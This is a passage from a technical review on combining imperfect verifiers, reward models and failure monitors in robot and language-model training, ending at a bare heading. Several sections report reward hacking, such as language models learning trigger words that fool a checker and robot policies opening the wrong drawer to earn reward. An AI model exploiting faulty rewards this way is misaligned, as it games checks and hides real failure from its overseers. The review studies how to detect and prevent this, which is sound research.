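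They tested this on eight simulated tasks, including closing a drawer and pressing a button, with three oracles for each. The method beat five other learning methods on all eight. When balancing a pole on a cart, the learner scored 645 with all three oracles but less than 600 with any one of them, so it had combined their strengths. Like REPaIR, the method uses the environment's reward to judge which oracle is good in which state. If that reward is a faulty verifier, the method will pick the oracles that exploit it best.

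### Weighted and unweighted verifiers

The largest test so far of how much weighting helps in practice used language models. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 verifiers to pick the best of 100 answers to each question in mathematics, science and general knowledge. When they used all the correct answers to set the weights, a weighted combination chose correctly up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average. When they used only 1% of the answers, accuracy fell by about 20% on average.

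Their system, Weaver, gets around this by estimating accuracies from agreement. It first turns every score into a yes or no and removes verifiers that are of little use. The 1% of labelled data serves to estimate how common correct answers are. For each pair of verifiers, Weaver then uses the equation

share both accept = share correct × a₁ × a₂ + share incorrect × b₁ × b₂

where a is the probability that a verifier accepts a correct answer and b the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. It searches for the values that best fit all the pairs at once. As in Dawid and Skene's method, the equation assumes independent errors.

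With the same verifiers, Weaver beat the plain average by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the dataset. With all 33 verifiers, it selected a correct answer 87.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer and 91.9% for a perfect selector. Gains shrank as the number of verifiers grew, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to verifiers that share biases on hard questions.

This seems to conflict with Kohli's finding that weighting judges by accuracy barely helped. The discrepancy is probably partly due to how much the verifiers differed in accuracy. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the MNLI items, so accurate weights would be nearly equal. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points, so weighting could make a much larger difference. Robot panels seem closer to Weaver's situation, since they may combine a precise joint sensor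 with a VLM that does little better than chance on assembly. But nobody in these studies tested Weaver on robots, and its 33 verifiers are far more than most robots will have.

### A verifier that is right on nine tasks and wrong on the tenth

Giving a verifier a single weight for all tasks can hide a task on which it is usually wrong. Suppose a robot does ten household tasks equally often. A VLM judges nine of them with 95% accuracy, but on the tenth, closing a glass drawer, it is right only 10% of the time. Two other verifiers are right 70% of the time on every task, and the three verifiers' errors are independent within each task.

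Over all ten tasks, the VLM is right 86.5% of the time, which gives it a log-odds weight of 1.86. The other two verifiers have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can never outvote it.

| Aggregation rule | Accuracy on the nine tasks | Accuracy on the glass drawer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.9% | 53.2% | 85.3% |
| One weight per verifier | 95% | 10% | 86.5% |
| Separate weights for each task | 95% | 90% | 94.5% |

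Compared with a majority vote, learning one weight per verifier improves the average result but makes results on the glass drawer task far worse. Learning separate weights for each task fixes this because the VLM's weight on the glass drawer becomes negative. A designer who looked only at the average would choose one weight per verifier and miss the problem.

The methods in this section divide as follows:

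| Method | What gets its own reliability estimate | What it checks the sources against |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Each verifier | The other verifiers |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Each expert | A reward model learned from all experts |
| Guo and colleagues | Each trainer | The combined verdict |
| Yamagata and colleagues | Each trainer | Rewards and feedback |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Each verifier, or each verifier at each difficulty level | The other verifiers and a few labels |
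| Kessler Faulkner and colleagues | Each action in each state | A reward assumed to be correct |
| Liu and colleagues | Each oracle in each state | The environment's reward |

The first four would all give the VLM a single, fairly high trust value and so trust it on the glass drawer. *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) states that Dawid and Skene's method does this because it assumes a worker's error rates are the same for every item of a given class. Hosseini and colleagues list their single trust value as a limitation, and Yamagata and colleagues propose separate estimates for groups of states as future work. Weaver's difficulty levels would help only if the glass drawer ended up in a different group from most of the other tasks.

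The two methods that work state by state could handle the glass drawer, but both need a reward that is already correct, and a robot that had one for every task would need the panel less.

Even with a correct reward, the benefit isn't guaranteed. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues came closest to testing this case, in a simulation where feedback was correct in 80% of states and wrong in the rest. They added REPaIR to three learning algorithms and compared each with ten fixed levels of trust. For one algorithm, REPaIR did significantly better than five of the ten levels and worse than two. For another, it did better than three and worse than three. For the third, it did better than none and worse than four. One likely reason is that REPaIR also discards some correct feedback, which does more harm when most of the feedback is correct.

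Without a correct reward, the designer can run Dawid and Skene's method separately for each task. On the glass drawer, the VLM would agree with each of the other verifiers on only 34% of attempts, while those two would agree with each other on 58%. With enough data, the designer could tell from this pattern that the VLM is the inverted one, provided that the other two are independent. But 100 attempts aren't enough, because chance alone could put the 58% anywhere from about 48% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected if the two sound verifiers were guessing at random.

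A few human labels are more efficient. If a person checks ten attempts at each task, a verifier with 95% accuracy will almost never be wrong on five or more of them, and one with 10% accuracy almost always will. A hundred checks would cover all ten tasks. They would catch this error because it depends on the task, and the designer can list the tasks in advance. The wrong-drawer failures that Luo and colleagues studied would be harder to catch because they occur within a single task, and ten random checks might include few of them before training has made them common.

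## Training experiments with wrong and combined rewards

Error rates measured on recorded attempts don't show what a policy will learn from a verifier's verdicts. The most controlled evidence on this comes from language models.

### Random flips and learnable errors

A common training method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and training favours the attempts whose reward is above the group's average. Suppose a share s of the attempts succeeds. A verifier with false-positive rate FP then gives an average reward of FP + J × s. As Gupta and Joshi explain, subtracting the group's average removes FP, and only J is left to scale the signal. On average, the attempts receive

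success: J × (1 − s)

failure: −J × s

If a quarter of the attempts succeed, a perfect verifier gives successes +0.75 and failures −0.25. A verifier that errs 20% of the time in each direction has J = 0.6 and gives +0.45 and −0.15 on average, so training moves in the same direction but more slowly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the noise increases here, so the signal falls to about 54% of full strength instead of 60%.

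Random errors therefore mostly slow learning. In one experiment from Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers trained the model Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, which made J 0.2. Its score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. When 50% of the rewards were flipped, which made J 0, the model learned nothing.

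Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much worse. In a set of arithmetic tasks, researchers made the checker wrongly accept answers with a particular feature, or trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When the trigger was opening the answer with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it before training.

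These numbers do not predict results for robots. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family, and one Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on the same mathematics problems when trained with completely random rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. But the contrast between random and learnable errors also appears in robot experiments.

### Same error rate, different policy

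Guan, Zhang and colleagues tested this contrast in ManiSkill, a robot simulator (*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, 2026). A robot arm had to put a cube in a tray or stack it on another cube. In each round, the arm made 100 attempts with randomly drawn settings, such as the height at which it released the cube. A VLM judged the attempts, and the next round's settings were drawn from a distribution fitted to the settings of the accepted attempts.

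For comparison, they shuffled the judge's verdicts among the successes and, separately, among the failures. In each round, this keeps the number of false positives and false negatives the same but makes them random. With the model Qwen3-VL-8B judging the tray task through a low front camera, the robot ended up as follows:

| Verdicts used for training | Success | Cube left on the table behind the tray |
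|---|---|---|
| As the judge gave them | 75.8% | 15.4% |
| Shuffled | 92.8% | 1.2% |

The judge's errors did far more damage in their original places than when shuffled, presumably because the tray hides a cube lying behind it. Guan and colleagues tested eight combinations of judge, task and camera, and the target failures were clearly more common with the original verdicts in only four. A scripted controller with a few adjustable settings ran the robot, so a neural network might respond differently.

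### Real robots trained on one learned reward

Wan and colleagues find three ways of evaluating a robot verifier in the literature: how well it agrees with human labels, how well a policy trained on it performs, and how it behaves when a policy searches for inputs that it scores wrongly. Lee and colleagues report the first two for RoboReward-8B, a model that scores a video of an attempt from 1 to 5. Robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues made more by pairing videos of successful attempts with instructions the robot hadn't carried out, or by cutting the videos short.

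They tested the model on 2,831 attempts with human-checked labels and measured how far, on average, its scores were from the labels. They then used it as the reward for a real robot arm, alongside Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robot reasoning, and a person who marked each attempt.

| Reward | Average error on the benchmark | Toy monkey moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
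| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | – | 75% | 90% |

The model with the lower benchmark error trained better policies. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation, where the correlation between reward accuracy and final performance was 0.83. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 50% and 75% on the monkey task could easily be chance, though the difference between 10% and 50% probably isn't.

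RoboReward-8B raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, although it performed poorly on *FailBench*, where even the best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. A reward model has to score successes above the failures that the policy being trained produces, but it doesn't have to judge every robot well.

A robot may never learn a task if its reward model misjudges success. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a general VLM as the only reward for a simulated arm that had to assemble a nut. The VLM often marked the task as complete too early. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

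### Success and wrong-drawer failures rise together

That kind of failure is easy to spot by measuring true success. The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues are more worrying because true success improved. As described earlier, training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures about as much as successes. Training on RoboReward-8B raised success by 5.9 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

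The effect carried over to a real arm. Luo and colleagues took policies trained in simulation and ran 120 trials for each reward, without further training:

| Reward used in simulation | Success | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

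The last row is a repair, described below. Anyone who tracked only success would have seen little difference between the three trained groups.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and β sets its strength. The best policy under this penalty produces each possible attempt with a probability proportional to

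probability under the starting policy × e^(reward / β)

When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average of all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were both far above the overall average, so both became more common, even though successes scored slightly higher.

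With a weaker penalty, the policy concentrates on the attempts that score highest. If those are attempts on the wrong drawer, they start to replace successful ones. This happened in some of the drawer experiments, and the success rate fell.

The formula also predicts when the problem won't occur. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore another cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. Luo and colleagues predicted the problem only when a similar-looking wrong cube was in that position. In that arrangement, training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In the two other arrangements they tested, wrong-cube stacks disappeared.

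A designer can therefore check a reward before training:

1. Run the starting policy. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

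The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction came before training. It requires the designer to name the failure in advance and the starting policy to produce that failure often enough to measure.

Some obvious repairs didn't work. Luo and colleagues tried setting the reward to zero whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction didn't mention, but the robot also nudged the other drawers during successful attempts, so those lost their reward too. They succeeded by changing the images instead. After each simulated attempt, they put every unmentioned object back in its original position, rendered the scene again and gave Robometer the new pictures. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have achieved nothing. This method needs no labels, but it requires a simulator during training.

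### The failures that remain after training

A judge can also become less reliable when its verdicts don't influence training. In another version of the tray experiment, Guan and colleagues selected attempts using the simulator's own record of success, while a VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, judged attempts without affecting the selection. As mentioned earlier, they found that after training the judge accepted a larger share of "hovers", attempts that ended with the gripper still holding the cube above the tray floor.

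| | No training | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers below the tray's rim, as a share of hovers | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| Hovers the judge accepted, as a share of hovers | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Hovers the judge accepted, as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

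When the cube hangs below the rim, the tray's wall can hide the gap from a low front camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training removed most hovers, but a larger share of the remaining ones were below the rim.

The last row matters for safety. Hovers became rare after training, so an attempt was less likely to end in an undetected one. But someone relying on the judge to catch the remaining hovers would miss half of them.

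Refitting the settings to all attempts, without selecting successes, also moved hovers below the rim (middle column), so part of the shift comes from how this controller updates its settings. Because successful releases and hovers share the same height setting, learning to release the cube lower may also lower the hovers. A neural policy may not link the two heights.

### Mean, minimum and disagreement penalties

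If one reward has a blind spot, the natural response is to add others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining reward scores for language models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how strongly disagreement is penalized.

Suppose three reward models score four kinds of robot attempt. The scores are made up, and λ is 0.5.

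| Attempt | Scores | Mean | Minimum | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary failure | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Failure that fools one model | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Failure that fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging the models' scores still gives a failure that fools one model more than twice the score of an ordinary failure. If most attempts are ordinary failures, that score is above average, so by Luo and colleagues' rule such failures become more common. The penalty reduces this incentive but removes it only if λ is about 1.9 or more. Taking the minimum removes it entirely, but one overly strict model could then suppress the reward for real successes.

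None of the three rules helps with a failure that every model scores as a success. The minimum even gives that failure a higher score than the real success, because the models' scores differ slightly for the success and not at all for the failure.

This is why training drives a policy towards errors that the models share, even if the policy has no information about the individual models. Failures that some models reject receive less reward, so they become less common, while failures that all the models accept keep their full reward. Suppose that 10 of 100 attempts succeed, one fails in a way that fools all the models, and the combined verdict correctly rejects the other 89. If the robot learns to reproduce only the accepted attempts, in the same proportions, about 91% of its attempts will succeed. The remaining 9% will all be failures that the combined verdict accepts, whereas before training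 it accepted only one failure in 90.

#### What the language-model experiments found

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on preferences from a much larger model, which stood in for human judgment. In some tests, they reversed 25% of the preference labels. They then used the reward models either to pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers from the policy or to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

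When the policy picked the best of several answers, the minimum and the disagreement penalty prevented the larger model's score from falling as selection became stronger. The mean did so only when the labels were clean. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy removed it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, this added penalty had to be twenty times larger, and the policy performed considerably worse.

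These results are encouraging, but the experiment didn't include a broken member. All five models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, including its wrong labels. They differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the data. Errors from the shared network or data would affect all of them.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles work better when each member is pretrained separately. To save computing power, the 2024 paper instead uses reward models that share one network except for their final layers, and takes the lowest score as the reward. Models that share a network presumably have more errors in common than separately pretrained ones.

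Using different models as evaluators doesn't always make the reward reliable either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics with four evaluators from different developers, one of which was the model being trained. The reward was the average logarithm of the probability that each evaluator gave to "Yes" when asked about a solution. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

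Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities should have made a single firm rejection count heavily. If one evaluator's probability of "Yes" drops from 50% to 1%, the average falls by about 0.98, but if the three others rise from 50% to 99%, it gains only about 0.51. The wrong solutions therefore probably persuaded most or all of the evaluators.

### Combined rewards in robot training

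Robot researchers often add a second reward to guide the robot during an attempt, because a robot that has just started training learns almost nothing from a verdict at the end. *VLA-RL* (2025) adds a learned progress score to a correct reward for finishing the task, and reports that this speeds up learning considerably.

Adding a correct reward to a learned score doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. If finishing is worth 1, a failed attempt can still match or outscore a successful one by collecting at least 1 more from the learned score. Whether this can happen depends on the scale of the two rewards and on how long an attempt can continue.

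Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, used no correct reward at all. Their method, VLMeg, first generates a video of how the robot might complete the task. At each step, the robot earns a bonus for resembling that video. If some moment of the attempt comes close enough to the end of the video, a VLM looks at the closest image and decides whether the task succeeded. The reward is

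bonus for resembling the video + λ × VLM's verdict

The choice of image strongly affects the verdict. In a test with a simulated tap, the VLM judged every success and failure correctly when the arm's position was close to the one in the reference video. When the two positions were far apart, the VLM accepted 20% of successes and 20% of failures, so J fell from 1 to 0. VLMeg beat five other VLM-based methods on all 12 simulated tasks and on three tasks with a real arm.

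Yet the two rewards in VLMeg can't correct each other very well. The generated video determines both the bonus and which attempts the VLM evaluates, and it also serves as the VLM's reference. If the video shows the wrong drawer opening, all three are wrong. Because the method adds the rewards, a robot whose attempt resembles the video keeps its bonus even when the VLM rejects the attempt.

Guan and colleagues tested a method closer to a vote. In the experiments where a judge selected the training data, they added a second condition that an attempt had to meet. In one version, the same VLM also had to accept an image from another camera. In another, they asked the VLM whether the gripper was still holding the cube and rejected the attempt if the answer was yes. A third version raised the judge's threshold without using extra evidence. The table shows final success in four of the eight settings.

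| Judge, task and camera | Judge alone | Second camera | Grasp question | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tray, front | 75.6% | 94.0% | 84.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, stacking, front | 91.4% | 93.8% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tray, oblique | 84.6% | 95.6% | 91.6% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stacking, front | 95.2% | 94.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% |

Training on the simulator's own verdicts gave 97.0%. Adding the second camera brought the robot within about three points of that in all eight settings, even though the same model judged both images. A new view can fix an error that comes from the old one. The two stricter rules also often helped, but in the second row the robot did about 20 points worse with them than with the judge alone. In a diagnostic test, the higher threshold in that setting kept only about a third of successes, so the robot lost most of its good examples.

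#### One wrong reward among several

None of these experiments deliberately makes one of several rewards wrong while keeping the others sound. Hosseini and colleagues, whose method learns how much to trust each expert, inverted the comparisons from one of four experts, but all four experts supplied comparisons to a single reward model.

Luo and colleagues came close in a different way. They trained a separate verifier on the simulator's labels for the drawer task, and it scored wrong-drawer failures below average. Training on this verifier alone raised success without increasing those failures. They also trained on the product of its score and Robometer's, which combined a reward that had a known blind spot with one that didn't. Their rule correctly predicted the direction of every significant change in that experiment too.

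The same rule gives an idea of what averaging would do. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer and its re-rendered version had these average scores:

| Reward | Wrong-drawer failures | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Mean of the two | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Averaging a wrong reward with a sound one still gives wrong-drawer failures a higher score than the average attempt, so the rule predicts that training would increase them. Robometer, the wrong reward, overrates these failures by 0.29, while the sound reward underrates them by only 0.08. It would take about four sound rewards like this one to cancel Robometer's error, so a majority of sound rewards, which protects a median or a vote, is not enough to protect a mean.

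The minimum would do better here, because its average on wrong-drawer failures can't exceed 0.19. Adding RoboReward-8B instead would not help, because it gives wrong-drawer failures and successes the same average score, 0.95. Nobody seems to have run these combinations, and the calculation applies only to the start of training.

### Measuring gains with a held-out panel

A rising reward can mean that the robot is improving or that it has found an error. One way to tell is to keep several verifiers out of the training and use them only to score the policy at intervals. The comparison fits in one number:

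gain ratio = panel's gain / training verifier's gain

If the training verifier's average verdict rises by 40 points and the panel's rises by 10, the ratio of the panel's gain to the training verifier's is 0.25, and most of the apparent improvement may not be real.

A ratio below 1 can occur without exploitation. If errors are random, average acceptance is FP + J × success rate, so a real improvement raises each verifier's acceptance in proportion to its J. For example, if success rises by 30 points, acceptance rises by 18 points for a training verifier with J = 0.6 and by 24 for a panel with J = 0.79, giving a ratio of 1.3. If the panel's J were lower than the training verifier's, the ratio would be below 1 even if the whole gain were real. A better baseline than 1 is therefore the panel's J divided by the training verifier's J, both measured before training. A ratio clearly below that baseline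 suggests that the policy is earning rewards for behaviour the panel doesn't accept.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a held-out panel to check language models that answered medical and scientific questions. During training, one verifier marked each answer against a list of criteria. The panel consisted of three stronger models from different developers. At each check, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had just started to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected, giving more weight to important criteria.

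| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weaker verifier, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Consistent with the panel's scores, the model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Designers can therefore also use this kind of check to decide when to stop training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a single held-out model in the same way for mathematics and found that one verifier's reward diverged from the held-out score after about 450 training iterations.

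The panel can't reveal errors that it also makes. In the medical and scientific experiment, when the panel graded answers against the list of criteria, it approved of the model trained with the stronger verifier. When judges compared whole answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness.

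A robot panel could miss wrong-drawer failures for a similar reason. Suppose a designer trains on Robometer and uses RoboReward-8B as the held-out check. Training raises successes by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Since RoboReward-8B gives both outcomes the same score on average, about half of the gain in its score would come from opening the wrong drawer. A joint sensor on the middle drawer is a far simpler verifier but would be a much better check.

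### Auditing accepted attempts

The remaining option is to find out whether some of the attempts really succeeded. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this is sometimes the only option. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. The training record contains the questions, the answers, the verdicts and everything computed from them. This record would be identical if all the accepted answers were correct, because the verifier would have returned the same verdicts, so no analysis of it can find the errors. Everitt and colleagues make a similar argument about a single corrupted reward.

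An audit adds the missing information by checking whether an accepted answer is correct. The simplest way to use audits is to lower the probability of the wrong answers they find. But correct answers often resemble wrong ones, so this can lower the probability of both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. With that rate fixed, any probability the correction takes from wrong accepted answers must go to correct accepted ones.

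They tested this on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |
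| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers even though almost all of them were wrong, so the problem was not visible in the reward. Auditing a quarter of the answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, because every wrong answer used the same trick and the correction generalised to the unaudited answers.

The test was easy because 30% of the examples Moya and colleagues had taught the model with before the reward training used the trick, so audits found it immediately. If only 2% of a robot's accepted attempts involve the wrong drawer, 50 random audits have a 36% chance of missing them all. Audits can also take a lot of work. If the reward accepted half of the attempts in a training run of 5,040, like those of Luo and colleagues, auditing a quarter of the accepted attempts would take 630 checks.

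How a designer uses the correct labels also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced a faulty checker with a perfect one on some steps. With the perfect checker on every tenth step, the model's progress was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the language model kept producing the trigger, which the faulty checker still rewarded on the remaining steps. The correction by Moya and colleagues directly targets the errors that the audits find, which may explain why fewer checks were enough, although the two experiments used different tasks.

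For robots, the audits could come from a person who inspects the drawer or from a sensor that is too slow or costly to use on every attempt. Moya and colleagues assume that audits are always right and that the verifier's errors stay fixed. A tired inspector would break the first assumption, and a camera that slips halfway through training would break the second. Moya and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work.

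## Tests of combined failure alarms while a robot acts

A failure alarm has to detect errors while the robot is still moving, early enough for stopping to help, whereas an audit detects them after an attempt has ended. A designer with several alarms can stop the robot when any of them fires (a union) or only when all of them do (agreement).

Suppose two monitors each raise false alarms on 5% of successful runs and miss 20% of failures, and their errors are independent.

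| Rule | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 5% | 20% |
| Stop if either fires | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% | 0.2² = 4% |
| Stop only if both fire | 0.05² = 0.25% | 1 − 0.8² = 36% |

Each rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and both effects are smaller when the monitors' errors are correlated. If the two monitors always raised false alarms on the same runs, the combined false-alarm rate would be 5% under either rule. Two published systems, Sentinel and FIPER, use opposite rules.

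### Sentinel: stop if either monitor fires

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, which divides failures into two kinds and uses a separate monitor for each. In an erratic failure, the robot keeps changing its plan, for example by switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In a progress failure, the robot acts consistently but doesn't complete the task, for example because it keeps pulling on the wrong drawer.

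The monitor for erratic failures, called STAC, checks whether the policy's successive plans agree:

1. The policy plans 16 actions ahead, carries out the first 4 or 8, and plans again, so two successive plans partly cover the same moments.
2. Each time, STAC samples 32 or 256 possible plans from the policy.
3. It measures how much the new set of plans differs from the previous set over the moments they share.
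4. It adds up these differences during the run and fires when the total passes a threshold. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from a set of successful runs.

Comparing whole sets of plans matters because a policy may have several good options and pick among them at random. In a box-closing task under changed conditions, a simpler version that compared the plan in progress with the most similar new one raised false alarms on 73% of successful runs. STAC raised them on 7%.

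The progress monitor is a VLM. It receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs "ok" or "failure". In the experiments it ran twice per attempt. It needs the video because GPT-4o classified every successful box-closing run as a failure when it was given only the latest image.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports results for each of two monitors and for their union. Each cell in the table below gives the share of failures detected, then the share of successes with a false alarm. The last column shows what the union would achieve if the monitors' errors were independent.

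| Test | STAC | VLM | Either fires | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% | 100%, 14% |
| Closing a box, progress failures | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% | 96%, 14% |
| Covering an object | 12%, 7% | about 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% | 87%, 14% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% | 98%, 10% |

(The 85% follows from the VLM's reported accuracy and false-alarm rate.)

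The combined alarm, which sounds when either monitor does, performs almost exactly as it would if the two monitors' errors were independent. The samples are small, with only 20 runs in the chair test, but the result differs sharply from those of the correlated judges in earlier sections. A likely reason is that STAC uses only the policy's planned actions, while the VLM uses only the video and the task description.

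Combining similar monitors worked less well. For the object-covering task, the VLM's answer was a majority vote over three differently worded prompts to one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each prompt alone detected between 76% and 94% of failures. The vote detected about 85%, but would have detected about 93% if the prompts' errors had been independent. However, its false alarm rate was 7%, compared with 7% to 23% for the individual prompts.

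The original paper reports that the union detected 18% more failures than either monitor alone. In overall accuracy, the union beat the better monitor only on progress failures in the box task, tied with it on the real robot, and did slightly worse in the other two tests. However, the better monitor was STAC in one test and the VLM in the others, so a designer who doesn't know which failures to expect can't choose the better one in advance.

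Agia gives three reasons for using a simple union:

- Sentinel uses no examples of failure, so there is nothing to tune weights on. Weights that suit one set of failures may also do badly on others.
- It is easy to see which monitor caused an alarm and how each affects the error rates.
- The monitors run at different speeds. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, and under a union STAC doesn't have to wait for it.

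The VLM's alarms also came late. In the box-closing task, which had a 24-second limit, STAC detected erratic failures under changed conditions after about 15 seconds on average and the VLM after 21. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate.

### FIPER: stop only if both monitors fire

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. Its system, FIPER, also has two monitors, but it raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds at the same time.

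One monitor measures how unfamiliar a scene is by comparing the outputs of two neural networks. Both take the policy's internal summary of the camera images as input. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. The gap between their outputs is therefore small for familiar scenes and larger for new ones.

The other monitor measures how undecided the policy is. It samples a batch of plans, divides the space around the gripper into cells, and counts how many plans put the gripper in each cell at each future moment. If a share pᵢ of the plans falls in cell i, the entropy at that moment is

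−Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

If half the plans go to one cell and half to another, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits. A robot that could sensibly grasp either of two objects therefore gets a low score, even though the variance of its plans would be high.

Römer and colleagues add up each score over a sliding window, so that one odd moment doesn't trigger an alarm. They require both monitors to fire because neither signal alone implies failure. A policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and it can be briefly uncertain during a successful run.

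The tests covered both rules on three simulated tasks and two real ones, with three ways of setting the thresholds. A constant threshold stays the same throughout the run. A band follows the typical score over time and is wide enough to contain whole successful runs. A per-step threshold is set separately for each step, which makes it more sensitive.

| Threshold | Rule | Failures detected | False alarms | J |
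|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | Both | 72% | 16% | 0.56 |
| Band | Either | 98% | 82% | 0.16 |
| Constant | Both | 59% | 13% | 0.46 |
| Constant | Either | 93% | 57% | 0.36 |
| Per-step | Both | 91% | 35% | 0.56 |
| Per-step | Either | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

Agreement did better with every threshold type, because these monitors were much more sensitive than Sentinel's. With the per-step threshold, the union stopped 95% of the runs that would have succeeded. But agreement also delayed alarms. With the band, its alarms came on average 47% of the way through the maximum run length, compared with 8% for the union. Römer and colleagues therefore suggest using the union when a failure could hurt someone or damage something expensive.

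The second monitor helped most in the real chair-pushing task, where adding it cut the false-alarm rate from 40% to 7% with no missed failures, though that task had only 20 test runs. In the three simulated tasks, the entropy monitor alone did almost as well as FIPER, with false-alarm rates at most three percentage points higher.

### When calibration guarantees hold

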